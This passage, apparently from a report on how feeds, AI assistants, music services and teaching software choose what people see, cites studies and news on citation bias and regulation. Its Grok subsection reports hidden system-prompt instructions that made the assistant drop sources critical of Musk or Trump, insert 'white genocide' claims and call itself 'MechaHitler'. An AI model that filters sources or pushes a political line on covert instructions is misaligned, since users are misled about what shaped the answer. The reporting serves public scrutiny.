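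Ibrahim and Girmay measured how misleading it is to treat every reading as separate evidence by shuffling the political labels among the accounts 3,000 times, so that any remaining difference had to be chance. They still found a significant gap in 95 per cent of the shuffles when they tested hourly readings, but in only 4 per cent when they tested accounts, close to the 5 per cent expected by chance.

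Their argument is convincing about the hourly readings and a little less so about the videos. The effect size was larger across videos than across accounts, because accounts that post a lot count for more when each video counts once. For Trump, the account-level confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.49, which includes the 0.40 found for videos, so 31 accounts were too few to rule out a gap of that size. Ibrahim and Girmay therefore also compared videos while adjusting for follower count, video age and the similarity of videos from the same account. The Trump gap was then no longer significant (p = 0.22).

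The right unit of analysis depends on how researchers drew the sample and what the platform is suspected of doing. If TikTok demoted whole accounts, the account is the natural unit. If it demoted single posts, researchers should look at posts, but they still can't treat a hundred videos by one campaigner as a hundred independent cases. Morosini and colleagues dealt with the same problem on X by basing their margins of error on the 14 personas instead of the 200,000 posts.

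### Whether anyone intended it

Evidence that a company intended a difference between two feeds has to come from its announcements, documents, code or staff, because even a good measurement of the difference doesn't show what caused it.

Sometimes a company says openly that it intends to show less of certain material, and researchers can measure the result. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares nearly a decade of data on how users reacted to news with changes Meta made openly, including the preference for friends and family in 2018, the reduction of civic content in 2021 and the ban on news in Canada in 2023.

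The rightward tilt on X is harder to explain. Musk can't be its only cause, because Huszár and colleagues found a rightward tilt before he arrived. Ranking for engagement could produce it even if nobody intended it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the algorithm promotes highly engaging political content, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. He thinks the change in attitudes may be a by-product of the competition for attention.

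*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives a comparable explanation for posts that link to unreliable sites. Such posts draw relatively many likes and reposts but relatively few replies. X's score is a weighted sum, so many likes can make up for few replies. In a simulation of the 2023 system, changing the weights did little to reduce this advantage. It is only a simulation, but in it unreliable sites gain exposure without anyone deciding to favour them.

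Efstratiou and colleagues looked for the cause of the tilt in data from February 2023, when another team had recorded the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 Americans at the same moment. They matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones. Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the algorithmic feeds of 179. President Biden's official account appeared in 74 chronological feeds and 68 algorithmic ones. Right-leaning accounts in general were more visible in the algorithmic feeds, for both Democrats and Republicans.

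The gain disappeared when the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, what kind of verification it had, and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it. They conclude that right-leaning accounts probably did well because of their behaviour and Musk's attention rather than their politics as such. This is good evidence that the code has no simple rule favouring the right.

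It is weaker evidence that the owner had nothing to do with the tilt. If Musk mostly replied to right-leaning accounts, and the system then spread whatever he touched, he contributed to the tilt, and a statistical adjustment for his attention removes that contribution from the result. The recordings also come from the weeks when, according to Platformer, Twitter was multiplying the scores of his posts. If the report is right, that change was deliberate, but it seems to have been meant to get Musk more views. Any benefit to the accounts he replied to may have been a side effect.

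## How AI assistants choose the news they report

People who get their news from an AI assistant see a short written answer, usually with a handful of links, instead of a front page or a feed. About 10 per cent of people now use a chatbot for news every week, up from 7 per cent in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Only 1 per cent call chatbots their main source of news. Use ranges from 5 per cent in the oldest age group to 17 per cent in the youngest. Press Gazette notes that use isn't rising in the UK or the US.

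These numbers cover standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, but not AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. People read those summaries without choosing to use an assistant, so the share who get some news from a language model is probably a good deal higher, although Google turns the summaries off for many searches about breaking news.

### From a question to an answer

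In 2025, public broadcasters asked four AI assistants, "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" A person asking such a question first chooses which assistant to use, what language to ask in and how to word the question. The model then typically turns the question into one or more search queries. A query about attacks on shipping will find different articles from one about civilian casualties. No employee chooses the query, but the company trained the model that writes it.

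The query goes to an index, a stored copy of web pages that programs called crawlers have collected. Publishers have some control because they can tell crawlers not to collect their pages, or license their articles to an AI company. Retrieval software ranks the matching pages and passes a few to the model. The engineers who built that software decided what counts as a good match and how many pages to pass on.

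The model receives the pages along with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and may specify what sort of source to trust. It then writes the answer and cites some of the pages. It can also add things it learned in training, which may have no source the reader can check. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, points out that any of these parts could cause a pattern in the citations, and that we can't determine which one did by observing the answers.

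### Blocked crawlers and licensed articles

Evidence from Britain shows that publishers can affect which news sources AI assistants cite. The think tank IPPR put 100 news queries to four AI tools and analysed more than 2,500 links. IPPR's *Revealed* reports that ChatGPT cited no BBC journalism, while Google's AI Overviews used the BBC for 52.5 per cent of the queries and Perplexity for 36 per cent. The BBC has tried to stop AI companies from using its content. ChatGPT seems to respect this, but Perplexity cites the BBC even though the BBC blocks its crawlers, according to Tobitt (2026) in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*. The BBC threatened Perplexity with legal action in 2025.

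*The Guardian* has licensed its journalism to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and ChatGPT cites it often. *The Telegraph* appeared in 4 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and *The Sun* in 1 per cent, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. The licence may explain some of this difference, but so may *The Guardian*'s lack of a paywall, and counting links can't show how much each contributes.

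OpenAI answered that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources and respects the choice of publishers such as the BBC. That is a fair defence of the company, but it doesn't help the person asking. When a trusted broadcaster such as the BBC withholds its reporting, the assistant answers from the remaining sources without telling the reader that the broadcaster is missing.

### One answer instead of a list

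A search engine still lists an article it ranks eleventh, so a reader who distrusts the first ten results can scroll down to it. When an AI assistant answers, the reader never learns which pages the software retrieved but the model didn't use.

Most people look at only the first few search results, so the difference between using a search engine and asking an assistant is smaller than it sounds. But those results appear under their publishers' own headlines, so a reader may notice that two newspapers disagree. An assistant can merge their accounts into one paragraph that hides the disagreement.

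Readers can check an AI assistant's answer by following its links. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 4 per cent of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19 per cent for search engines. Only 9 per cent of respondents use chatbots for news, which explains most of the gap. More than two in five of those users therefore say they click through regularly. They probably overstate this. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, cites an estimate that readers click about one AI citation link in twenty.

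Users don't seem to reward good sourcing either. Yang analysed 1,534 cases in which people compared two answers to the same question and picked the better one. They tended to pick the longer answer, and the political leaning and quality of the cited outlets made no significant difference. An assistant that dropped an outlet would therefore probably lose few users over it.

### How few outlets get the citations

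The same dataset contains 366,087 citations from people's conversations with 12 models between March and May 2025. About 9 per cent led to news outlets. The 20 most-cited outlets received 67.3 per cent of the news citations from OpenAI's models, compared with 31.9 per cent from Google's and 28.5 per cent from Perplexity's. The news agency Reuters received 22.8 per cent of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and the Associated Press received 12.2 per cent. Many newspapers reprint agency reports, so some of this concentration may arise because OpenAI's models cite the agencies directly for reporting that other models cite from various newspapers.

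Yang also found a political imbalance. Depending on the company, left-leaning outlets received 14.5 to 26.3 per cent of news citations and right-leaning outlets received 0.3 to 1.2 per cent. The rest went to outlets in the centre. The labels are based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared an outlet's articles on Twitter. Like the complaint about Apple News, the count lacks a baseline because it doesn't show how much right-leaning outlets had published on the questions people asked.

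Carragher supplies a baseline by comparing citations with the traffic that news sites receive. The yardstick is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition regulators use to judge mergers:

HHI = sum of (each outlet's percentage share)²

If four outlets have 25 per cent each, the index is 4 × 625 = 2,500. If one has 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, it is 4,900 + 300 = 5,200, or 2.08 times as high. Carragher's median ratio for Gemini is also 2.08.

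| System | Concentration of citations ÷ concentration of traffic, by outlet | The same, by owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

Popularity only partly explains which outlets assistants cite. The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of 76 countries. The median correlation between different assistants' rankings of outlets was 0.65, but it would be about 0.26 if popularity were all the rankings had in common. Something else leads different companies' assistants to the same sources, and Carragher's data can't show what it is.

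Some concentration may be unavoidable because an answer has room for only a few links, but an assistant could cite different outlets in different answers. The citation counts come from a commercial panel weighted towards English and the United States.

Carragher also compares a media merger with a hypothetical shift to AI search. In October 2026 Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner and raised the study's measure of American media concentration by 9.9 per cent. The measure would rise by 33.3 per cent if all search traffic passed through AI Overviews and readers visited sources in proportion to how often the Overviews cited them. The second condition is a strong assumption, since people rarely click the links. Still, regulators can review a merger before it happens, while Google needs no one's permission to change its citations.

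### Whether the sources support the answer

A citation is of little use if the cited page does not support the answer. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested for this with the BBC in one of the largest studies of its kind, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries collected answers to 30 common questions from the free versions of four assistants, in 14 languages. Journalists then judged 2,709 of the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and any editorial comment the assistants had added.

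The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers. These included claims that the cited page doesn't support and answers with no source. 20 per cent of answers had significant problems with accuracy.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
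| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raises the averages a lot. Without it, about 34 per cent of answers would have had a significant problem and about 18 per cent a sourcing problem. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a line from a satirical radio segment as fact. It credited Radio France and linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information.

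Unlike in ordinary use, each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The study is therefore a good test of how assistants represent a named source, but a poor guide to which sources they would choose themselves. The request may also have caused some of the sourcing errors by leading assistants to credit a broadcaster whose pages they hadn't found. The judges worked for the broadcasters involved, so they knew the material well but had an interest in the result.

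The BBC had run an earlier round alone, and the share of answers with significant problems in its sample fell from 51 per cent in that round to 37 per cent in the international one. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but no second international round seems to have appeared. The published error rates therefore describe assistants that are about a year and a half old.

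### What readers gain

People use assistants for things that a newspaper or a feed does badly. The Reuters Institute found that among those who get news from chatbots, 42 per cent ask follow-up questions and 30 per cent use them to make a story easier to understand. A third give translation into their preferred language as a reason for using them. Someone who gave up on a long article about tariffs may well understand more after asking an assistant three questions, even if one of the answers has a poor citation. Of the citations that Yang could match to a quality rating, roughly 90 to 96 per cent went to high-quality outlets.

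Translation could matter most where the press is least free. In Hong Kong and Turkey, checking whether a source is reliable ranks high among the uses of chatbots. But the language of a question affects which sources the answer draws on. Carragher found that, compared with English prompts, Russian prompts produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media, and Mandarin prompts produced 2.5 times as many to Chinese state media.

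Across 16 countries, assistants questioned in the national language cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic. State outlets' share of citations matched their share of traffic almost exactly, while commercial outlets' share of citations was only 61 per cent of their share of traffic. Russia and China account for most of the effect, and a separate comparison that treated each of ten countries as one case found no significant preference. A reader in Moscow could get around the problem by asking the assistant to search in English and answer in Russian, but only if they knew about it.

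### The hidden instructions in Grok

All of these patterns can arise without anyone intending them. An instruction in a system prompt is different, because somebody wrote it in plain words. Three episodes in 2025 involved Grok, the assistant made by Musk's company xAI. Grok also answers questions publicly on X.

In February, users found that Grok's prompt, which xAI let people read, included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, that Musk wasn't involved, and that xAI had reversed it at once. The instruction excluded a class of articles before Grok began writing, so Grok could follow it without writing anything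 false, and every remaining citation could have been accurate.

In May 2025, people who asked Grok about baseball or video games got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, echoing views that Musk had posted, Newsday reported. xAI said that an unauthorised change on 14 May had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Someone had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The replies were easy to notice because they appeared in unrelated conversations. If they had appeared only when people asked about South Africa, users might have taken them for Grok's ordinary answer.

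xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where, IT-Online reported, the public could comment on every change.

The next change, in July, was apparently official. The new prompt included an instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Two months earlier, the prompt had contained only a warning against deferring automatically to mainstream media (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). The July prompt also included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims that Grok could substantiate. Within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness (Michigan Public, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*).

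xAI's later apology blamed something else. It said that a software update on 7 July had brought back a set of outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One of them described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison looked for that sentence in the public record of Grok's prompts and didn't find it. xAI was updating the record by hand, writes Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, who wanted the company to publish each new prompt automatically.

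Publishing its prompts, xAI's remedy in May, missed the instruction that the company blamed in July. Publishing prompts is still worthwhile, because February's instruction might have lasted much longer if nobody outside the company could have read it. But as with X's ranking code, readers can't confirm that the company is running what it has published.

### Rules on AI summaries

Regulators have started with Google because publishers can hardly refuse it. The Next Web's *UK regulator imposes new rules on Google search, including an AI-training opt-out* reports that a publisher that blocked Google's crawler would vanish from search results, while one that allowed it would supply material for the summaries that keep readers from visiting its site.

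On 3 June 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and other AI search features. Publishers may also refuse to let Google use their content for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Google must credit publishers with clear links, and has nine months to make all the changes. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), which followed on 17 June, requires Google to rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features, and to give publishers a way to complain about changes that harm them.

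In December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google. It suspects that Google uses publishers' work in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, its conversational search, without paying them properly or letting them refuse. The investigation has no legal deadline, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct*.

An opt-out strengthens publishers when they negotiate with Google, but it may hurt readers. If the best newsrooms opt out of the summaries, Google will write them from other newsrooms' work, much as ChatGPT answers British questions without the BBC. The ranking rule comes closer to protecting readers, but the British orders cover only Google's search service, not ChatGPT or Grok.

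IPPR wants AI companies to pay for news through collective licences that include small publishers as well as large ones. It also proposes standard "nutrition labels" that show where an answer comes from and what shaped it, according to the Public Interest News Foundation's *Could AI be a 'force for good' in local news?*. To be useful, a label would have to name the major outlets that the assistant couldn't use and disclose any instruction about which sources to trust, because a list of the cited outlets alone would add little to the links already in the answer.

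## How music services decide what gets heard

A listener who starts a playlist on Spotify, or lets the music run on after an album ends, may hear thirty songs in a row that she didn't pick. Much of the dispute over how services choose these songs is about money. If Spotify paid record labels more but recommended the same songs, the labels would be richer, but no musician would be heard more or less. Commercial terms affect freedom of expression when they change which musicians reach listeners or how wide a range of music people hear.

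### Listeners, sound and staff

A common way to recommend a song is to look at what else its listeners play. One simple measure of how closely two songs belong together is:

similarity = people who play both ÷ √(people who play the first × people who play the second)

If 400 people play song A, 900 play song B and 300 play both, the similarity is 300 ÷ √(400 × 900) = 0.5, and the service will probably offer A to fans of B. If a new song has four listeners and three of them also play B, its similarity is only 3 ÷ √(4 × 900) = 0.05, even though the share of its listeners who play B is the same as for A. Services use more elaborate mathematics than this, but every version of the method needs listening data, and a new musician has hardly any.

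Software can get around this by analysing the recording itself, for instance its tempo and instruments. Researchers at Deezer (2025), a streaming service based in Paris, combined this with a psychological theory of memory called ACT-R, which helps to predict when people want to hear a familiar song again. In its basic form, the theory gives each song an activation that depends on how long ago the listener played it:

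activation = ln(sum of t^−0.5 over all earlier plays), where t is the time since each play

A song that a listener played one, four and nine days ago has an activation score of ln(1 + 0.5 + 0.33), or about 0.6. One she played once, 100 days ago, scores −2.3. A song she has never played has no plays to add up, so a system based on memory alone can't recommend it. Deezer's researchers therefore use the audio to predict a new track's activation. This gives unknown musicians a chance, probably a better one if they sound like something the listener already enjoys.

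Staff also make playlists by hand, and these can introduce a song that has neither an audience nor a familiar sound.

Commercial terms can affect which music gets heard. A service can raise a song's score because the song's owner accepts less money, or fill a playlist with music that costs the service less.

### What a place on a playlist is worth

In *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery* (2018), Aguiar and Waldfogel made the best-known estimate of how much Spotify's own playlists affect a song's streams. They compared songs' streams before and after Spotify added them to its biggest playlists or removed them. A place on Today's Top Hits, which then had 18.5 million followers, added almost 20 million streams. They valued those streams at between $116,000 and $163,000.

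Editors tend to pick songs that are already on the rise, so comparing a song's streams before and after it is added may overstate the playlist's effect. *Platforms, Promotion, and Product Discovery* also compares songs that just made or just missed algorithmic top-50 lists. Songs in 50th and 51st place are about equally popular, so a sharp difference in their later streams is probably due to the list. *Platforms, Power, and Promotion* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2020), a later version of the research, relied on this kind of comparison and still found large effects.

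Those figures come from the late 2010s, and the largest is for one enormous playlist. Newer research described in UNSW BusinessThink's *How playlists shape music streaming revenue and demand* also covers playlists with few followers. Songs gained 21.6 per cent more streams on the most-followed fifth of playlists and none on the least-followed fifth. In simulations, an average listing added about 7 per cent of a song's usual revenue over 90 days and another 2.1 per cent over the next 90.

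A 21.6 per cent gain in streams earns very little for a musician who starts with few listeners. If her song had 100,000 streams, a popular playlist would add 21,600. At the rates implied by the 2018 study, those would earn $125 to $176 before her label takes its share, so the new listeners may matter more to her than the money.

### Which labels the playlists favour

*Platform Power Struggle*, by Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, studied Spotify's playlists from 2017 to 2020 and found that they favoured independent labels over the three major record companies (Universal, Sony and Warner), contrary to what musicians outside the majors often suspect. The share of new-music promotion that went to independent labels rose from 38 per cent in late 2017 to 55 per cent in early 2020.

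That rise alone doesn't show favouritism, because independent labels might have been releasing better songs. So the researchers looked at how songs did after they were promoted. If a playlist gives two groups of songs the same prominence and one group later does worse, the playlist favoured that group. By this test, Spotify promoted new independent songs more than their later success justified, at least compared with playlists that the major labels ran themselves.

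The test compares Spotify's playlists with the major labels' playlists, which presumably favour the majors' own songs, so Spotify could appear to favour independents just by being neutral. The test also judges what a song deserved by its later success, which is a commercial standard. An editor who gives difficult jazz a little more room than the market does would fail the test, even though this is useful to listeners.

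Spotify also had a business reason to promote independents. It depends on the majors' catalogues, and Aguiar and colleagues think the change helps to explain why the majors' share of its royalty payments reportedly fell. The same decisions made playlists more varied and strengthened Spotify's bargaining position. Whatever the motive, more independent musicians reached listeners, which is what matters for freedom of expression.

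### Lower royalties for more recommendation

Spotify's Discovery Mode lets a label or artist mark certain songs as a priority. Spotify's ranking formula then gives those songs a higher score, so some of its automatic features, such as song radio, are more likely to pick them. In return, the label or artist accepts a lower royalty on the streams those features produce.

The usual figure for the cut is 30 per cent. For the rights holder to break even, the affected streams must rise by:

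cut ÷ (1 − cut) = 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 43 per cent

If a quarter of a song's streams come through the affected features, its total streams have to rise by about 11 per cent. The required increase is smaller if people who discover the song later choose to play it themselves, because those plays earn the full rate.

The gain also depends on how many others take part. Suppose ten songs share 1,000 automatic plays, each play normally earns one unit, and total listening doesn't grow.

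| Who takes part | Plays of a participating song | Its earnings | Earnings of each other song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 100 |
| One song, whose plays rise by half | 150 | 105 | 94 |
| All ten songs | 100 | 70 | – |

The first song to join earns slightly more, at the expense of the other nine. This gives them a reason to join too, but once all ten have joined, each is back to 100 plays and earns 30 per cent less than before. Spotify keeps the difference. The example is simplified, since real listening can grow and songs differ in quality, but it explains why musicians may dislike the scheme and still sign up.

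In November 2025 a subscriber, Genevieve Capolongo, sued Spotify in New York over Discovery Mode. She says she had assumed the recommendations followed her taste, but she kept hearing the same major-label tracks in playlists Spotify called personalised. The complaint, *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025), calls Discovery Mode a modern form of payola, the practice of secretly paying radio stations to play records. American regulators acted against payola in the 1930s, the 1960s and the 2000s.

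Spotify called the claims "nonsense", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify calls ‘payola’ lawsuit ‘nonsense’ as class action targets playlist practices*. It says that Discovery Mode is transparent and that many independent musicians use it (AllHipHop's *Spotify Denies Payola Allegations In New Class Action*). The second point has some force, because an unknown band can't afford billboards, and a scheme with no upfront fee may be its cheapest way to find an audience. But payola was objectionable mainly because listeners mistook a paid choice for a DJ's honest one, and Spotify's listeners can't tell from a general explanation on its website which of the songs they hear were promoted.

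No court has decided whether Discovery Mode deceives anyone. On 30 April 2026 Judge John Koeltl sent Capolongo's dispute with Spotify to private arbitration, because she had agreed to arbitrate when she opened her account. Legal Newsline reports that he saw no sign that the arbitrators' rules would deny her a fair hearing. He also permanently dismissed the claims she brought on behalf of other subscribers, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit*. The IP Press' *Capolongo v. Spotify and Platform-Controlled Dispute Design* objects that Spotify designed the system that handles complaints about its own conduct. Even if Capolongo wins, the result will bind only her and Spotify, and other listeners may never learn how the recommendations worked.

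The size of the royalty cut is a matter between Spotify and the rights holders. The listener's complaint is closer to a freedom of expression issue, because she can't properly judge a recommendation without knowing that someone paid for it.

### Low-cost music for the background

The journalist Liz Pelly reported in *Harper's Magazine* and in her book *Mood Machine* (2025) that Spotify had an internal programme called "Perfect Fit Content". Production companies supplied tracks on terms cheaper for Spotify, and these tracks filled playlists for sleeping, studying or dinner. The musicians often worked for a flat fee under invented artist names. By 2023, according to Pelly, more than 150 playlists consisted almost entirely of such music.

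Spotify denied that it had encouraged staff to add these tracks. In response to earlier reports about "fake artists" in 2017, it said that it had never created any and that it paid royalties on everything in its playlists. Neither answer rules out Pelly's main point that outside companies made the music and that it cost Spotify less.

A jazz pianist who loses her place on a dinner playlist loses income, which is a commercial harm. She also loses listeners, but few of them were looking for a particular pianist, and most will be content with any pleasant piano music. The harm to expression grows if the practice spreads through a whole genre. Ambient and quiet jazz musicians depend heavily on background playlists, so if cheap tracks fill most of the places, people who might have become attached to an artist will rarely come across one.

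### Deezer's rule for AI-generated tracks

Deezer openly excludes fully AI-generated music from its recommendations. Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that the service receives nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. They account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Deezer's software detects them, removes them from algorithmic recommendations and keeps them out of staff playlists. It did this to more than 42 million tracks between January 2025 and August 2026.

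According to Deezer (2026), the tracks stay on the service and have carried a label since June 2025. Users can still search for them, but Deezer has promised to add a switch by the end of 2026 that removes them from a user's search results. Until a user turns that switch on, the rule affects only what Deezer suggests.

Deezer justifies the rule mainly as a way to fight fraud. Streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to streams, so a fraudster can upload thousands of generated songs, have bots play them and collect money that would have gone to others. Deezer found that up to 85 per cent of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If the same proportion held for the current figures, genuine streams of these tracks would make up as little as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams on Deezer. But Deezer already withholds royalties for fake streams,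 and a rule aimed only at fraud would not need to hide AI-generated tracks that aren't used for it.

Listeners seem more interested in knowing when music is AI-generated than in avoiding it. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer (2026) and found that 72 per cent of streaming users wanted to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music. Only 41 per cent wanted to filter it out, down from 45 per cent a year earlier, and 61 per cent would listen to it at least once out of curiosity.

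The survey also found that 74 per cent of streaming users believed they had no AI-generated music in their playlists. According to Deezer, 57 per cent of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October had at least one AI-generated track. The two figures cover different groups, and a single track was enough to count. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, so it has an interest in showing that people need it. Still, in an earlier blind test by Ipsos, 97 per cent of people couldn't tell two AI-generated songs from a human one, and most of them would have no way to know which songs were AI-generated without a label.

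Detection errors are the main risk to human musicians. On a peak day, Deezer probably receives nearly as many human-made tracks as generated ones. If its software wrongly flagged one human-made track in a thousand, close to 90 songs would disappear from recommendations that day. A public label at least lets a musician notice the mistake and complain, which the creator of a secretly demoted video can't do.

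Spotify took a different approach. In summer 2025, its personalised Discover Weekly playlists included songs by a rock band that turned out to be AI-generated. Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) reported that August that Spotify was not taking steps to label such music. Someone at each company has decided how widely AI-generated songs may be spread, but only Deezer's users could know what the decision was.

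### Laws on the visibility of local music

Some governments think their own country's musicians get too little exposure when market forces and listening data decide what is played. Canada has long set quotas for Canadian music on the radio, where a regulator can count the songs. A quota is harder to apply to a streaming service, where every listener hears something different.

In 2023 the Online Streaming Act extended Canada's broadcasting law to streaming services. The Government of Canada's *Broadcasting Act* (1991), as amended, requires online services to "clearly promote and recommend Canadian programming" in English, French and Indigenous languages. The broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, may issue orders about how easily people can discover Canadian works, but the Act forbids it to require "a specific computer algorithm or source code". The CRTC can therefore require a result, while the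 company chooses how to achieve it. Spotify might, for example, give Canadian songs more weight in its recommendations or add them to playlists by hand, but if it has to make them easier to discover, it has to change what some people hear.

The CRTC (2026) published its discoverability framework in May. It defines a work as discoverable if the service makes it available and visible to people, "including when an audience member is not actively seeking such content". The CRTC wants Canadian songs to appear in ordinary playlists and recommendations as well as in Canadian sections. It set no quota, because there is no accepted way to measure visibility and services don't share a definition of a Canadian song. Instead, each company will measure its starting point and propose its own commitments, and the CRTC will review the results after three years of reporting.

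The CRTC's choice of measure will make a large difference. If the CRTC counts how often a service displays Canadian songs, the service can comply by showing songs that people skip. Those skips may cause the recommender to rate the songs poorly and offer them less often elsewhere, including abroad. If the CRTC counts listening instead, the service will be responsible for what its customers choose to play.

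One commissioner, Bram Abramson, dissented because he wanted the basic data first. He wrote that software can identify an obscure song from a hummed melody, yet services have no data feed that tells them which songs are Canadian. He warned that companies would report on themselves using measures that nobody could compare. The CRTC launched a free database of Canadian music on 29 October, which should help identify these songs but doesn't settle how to measure their visibility.

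The streaming companies object to the rules in principle. Their trade association, DIMA, wrote in *Let Canadians Choose* (2026) that "Canadians, not the CRTC, should decide what music they discover and enjoy." DIMA's members include Amazon, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube, its head told the regulator (Davies, 2025, *DIMA Remarks Before CRTC*). The slogan omits the companies' own role, since listeners decide what to search for and skip, but the service decides what to offer them. As Discovery Mode shows, a rights holder can pay to influence that offer. DIMA has a stronger argument when it complains that the CRTC published the framework before finishing its separate policy on audio. The regulator says that more decisions on music may follow.

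Unlike China's requirement to promote "mainstream values", Canada's rule selects music by origin and language, regardless of what the songs express. It helps listeners who would enjoy local music if they came across it, and musicians in a small market next to a very large one. But each place given to a Canadian song is taken from another song, perhaps one by an equally obscure musician from Senegal. The music service also has an interest, since choosing songs is a form of editing, and the Act requires the regulator to respect the freedom of expression and "programming independence" of broadcasters and creators.

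The dispute over payments is separate from the question of what streaming services recommend, although the two often appear together in the news. The CRTC ordered streaming companies to pay part of their revenue towards Canadian content. Legree (2026) reports in *Streamers refuse to make scheduled ‘Cancon’ payments under Online Streaming Act* that they withheld the sums due on 31 August. The government had said in June that it would rather provide $600 million a year itself, but by mid-November it still wouldn't say whether the companies would have to pay in future (BNN Bloomberg, *Federal government won’t clarify stance on possibility of future streamer payments*, 2026). The money affects which works get made, but who pays it is mainly a commercial and fiscal question, since a company could pay in full and still recommend no Canadian music.

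American pressure targets both. The visibility rules helped end trade talks between Canada and the United States in August, and the CRTC decided to go ahead with them anyway, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes* (2026). Collins (2026), in *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators*, reports that an industry group representing Amazon, Google and Apple has since asked the White House to press Canada to scrap the whole Act.

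Quebec has gone further than the federal government. In December 2025 its legislature unanimously passed a law that allows the government to set minimum levels of French-language content on services such as Spotify and Netflix (BNN Bloomberg, *Quebec targets streaming giants with new bill on French-language content*, 2025). The law covers music and video platforms and makers of smart televisions, according to Fasken (2026). Blakes notes that it leaves important details to later regulations. Those details will determine whether the law changes much. Spotify's catalogue already contains a vast number of French songs, so a minimum share of the catalogue would do little for a Montreal singer whose songs Spotify never recommends.

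According to Joli-Coeur, Fekete and colleagues, the bill as introduced would also have added a right to discover French-language culture to Quebec's human rights charter. The European Court's *Leander* rule only stops a government from blocking communication between a willing speaker and a listener. A right to discoverability would require someone to connect them, and in practice that would be a private company, through its recommender.

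## How teaching software decides what a student learns next

A student using adaptive learning software usually can't skip the next task the way a Spotify listener can skip a song, because her school chose the program and her marks may depend on finishing it. The software often chooses that task by a much simpler method than a feed uses, one that anyone with a calculator can follow.

To build a program that teaches fractions, designers first draw a skill map, a chart of what students should learn and in what order. For instance, students learn to compare 1/3 with 1/4 before they learn to add them. Writers then fill a question bank and tag each question with the skill it tests. After every answer, the software updates its estimate of how likely the student is to have mastered the skill. She gets more questions on that skill until the estimate reaches a threshold, then moves on to the next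 skill on the map.

### Two right answers or three

A common way to make the estimate is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s for a program that taught computer programming. (Anderson also created ACT-R, the theory of memory behind some of Deezer's recommendations.) The method assumes that a student either has or hasn't mastered a skill, and it needs four numbers:

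- Starting mastery, here 0.30, is the chance that she knew the skill before the first question.
- Guess, here 0.20, is the chance that a student who hasn't mastered the skill gets a question right anyway.
- Slip, here 0.10, is the chance that a student who has mastered it gets a question wrong.
- The learning rate, here 0.15, is the chance that a student who didn't know the skill picks it up while working on a question.

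If P is the current estimate, a correct answer changes it in two steps:

P after the answer = P × (1 − slip) ÷ [P × (1 − slip) + (1 − P) × guess]

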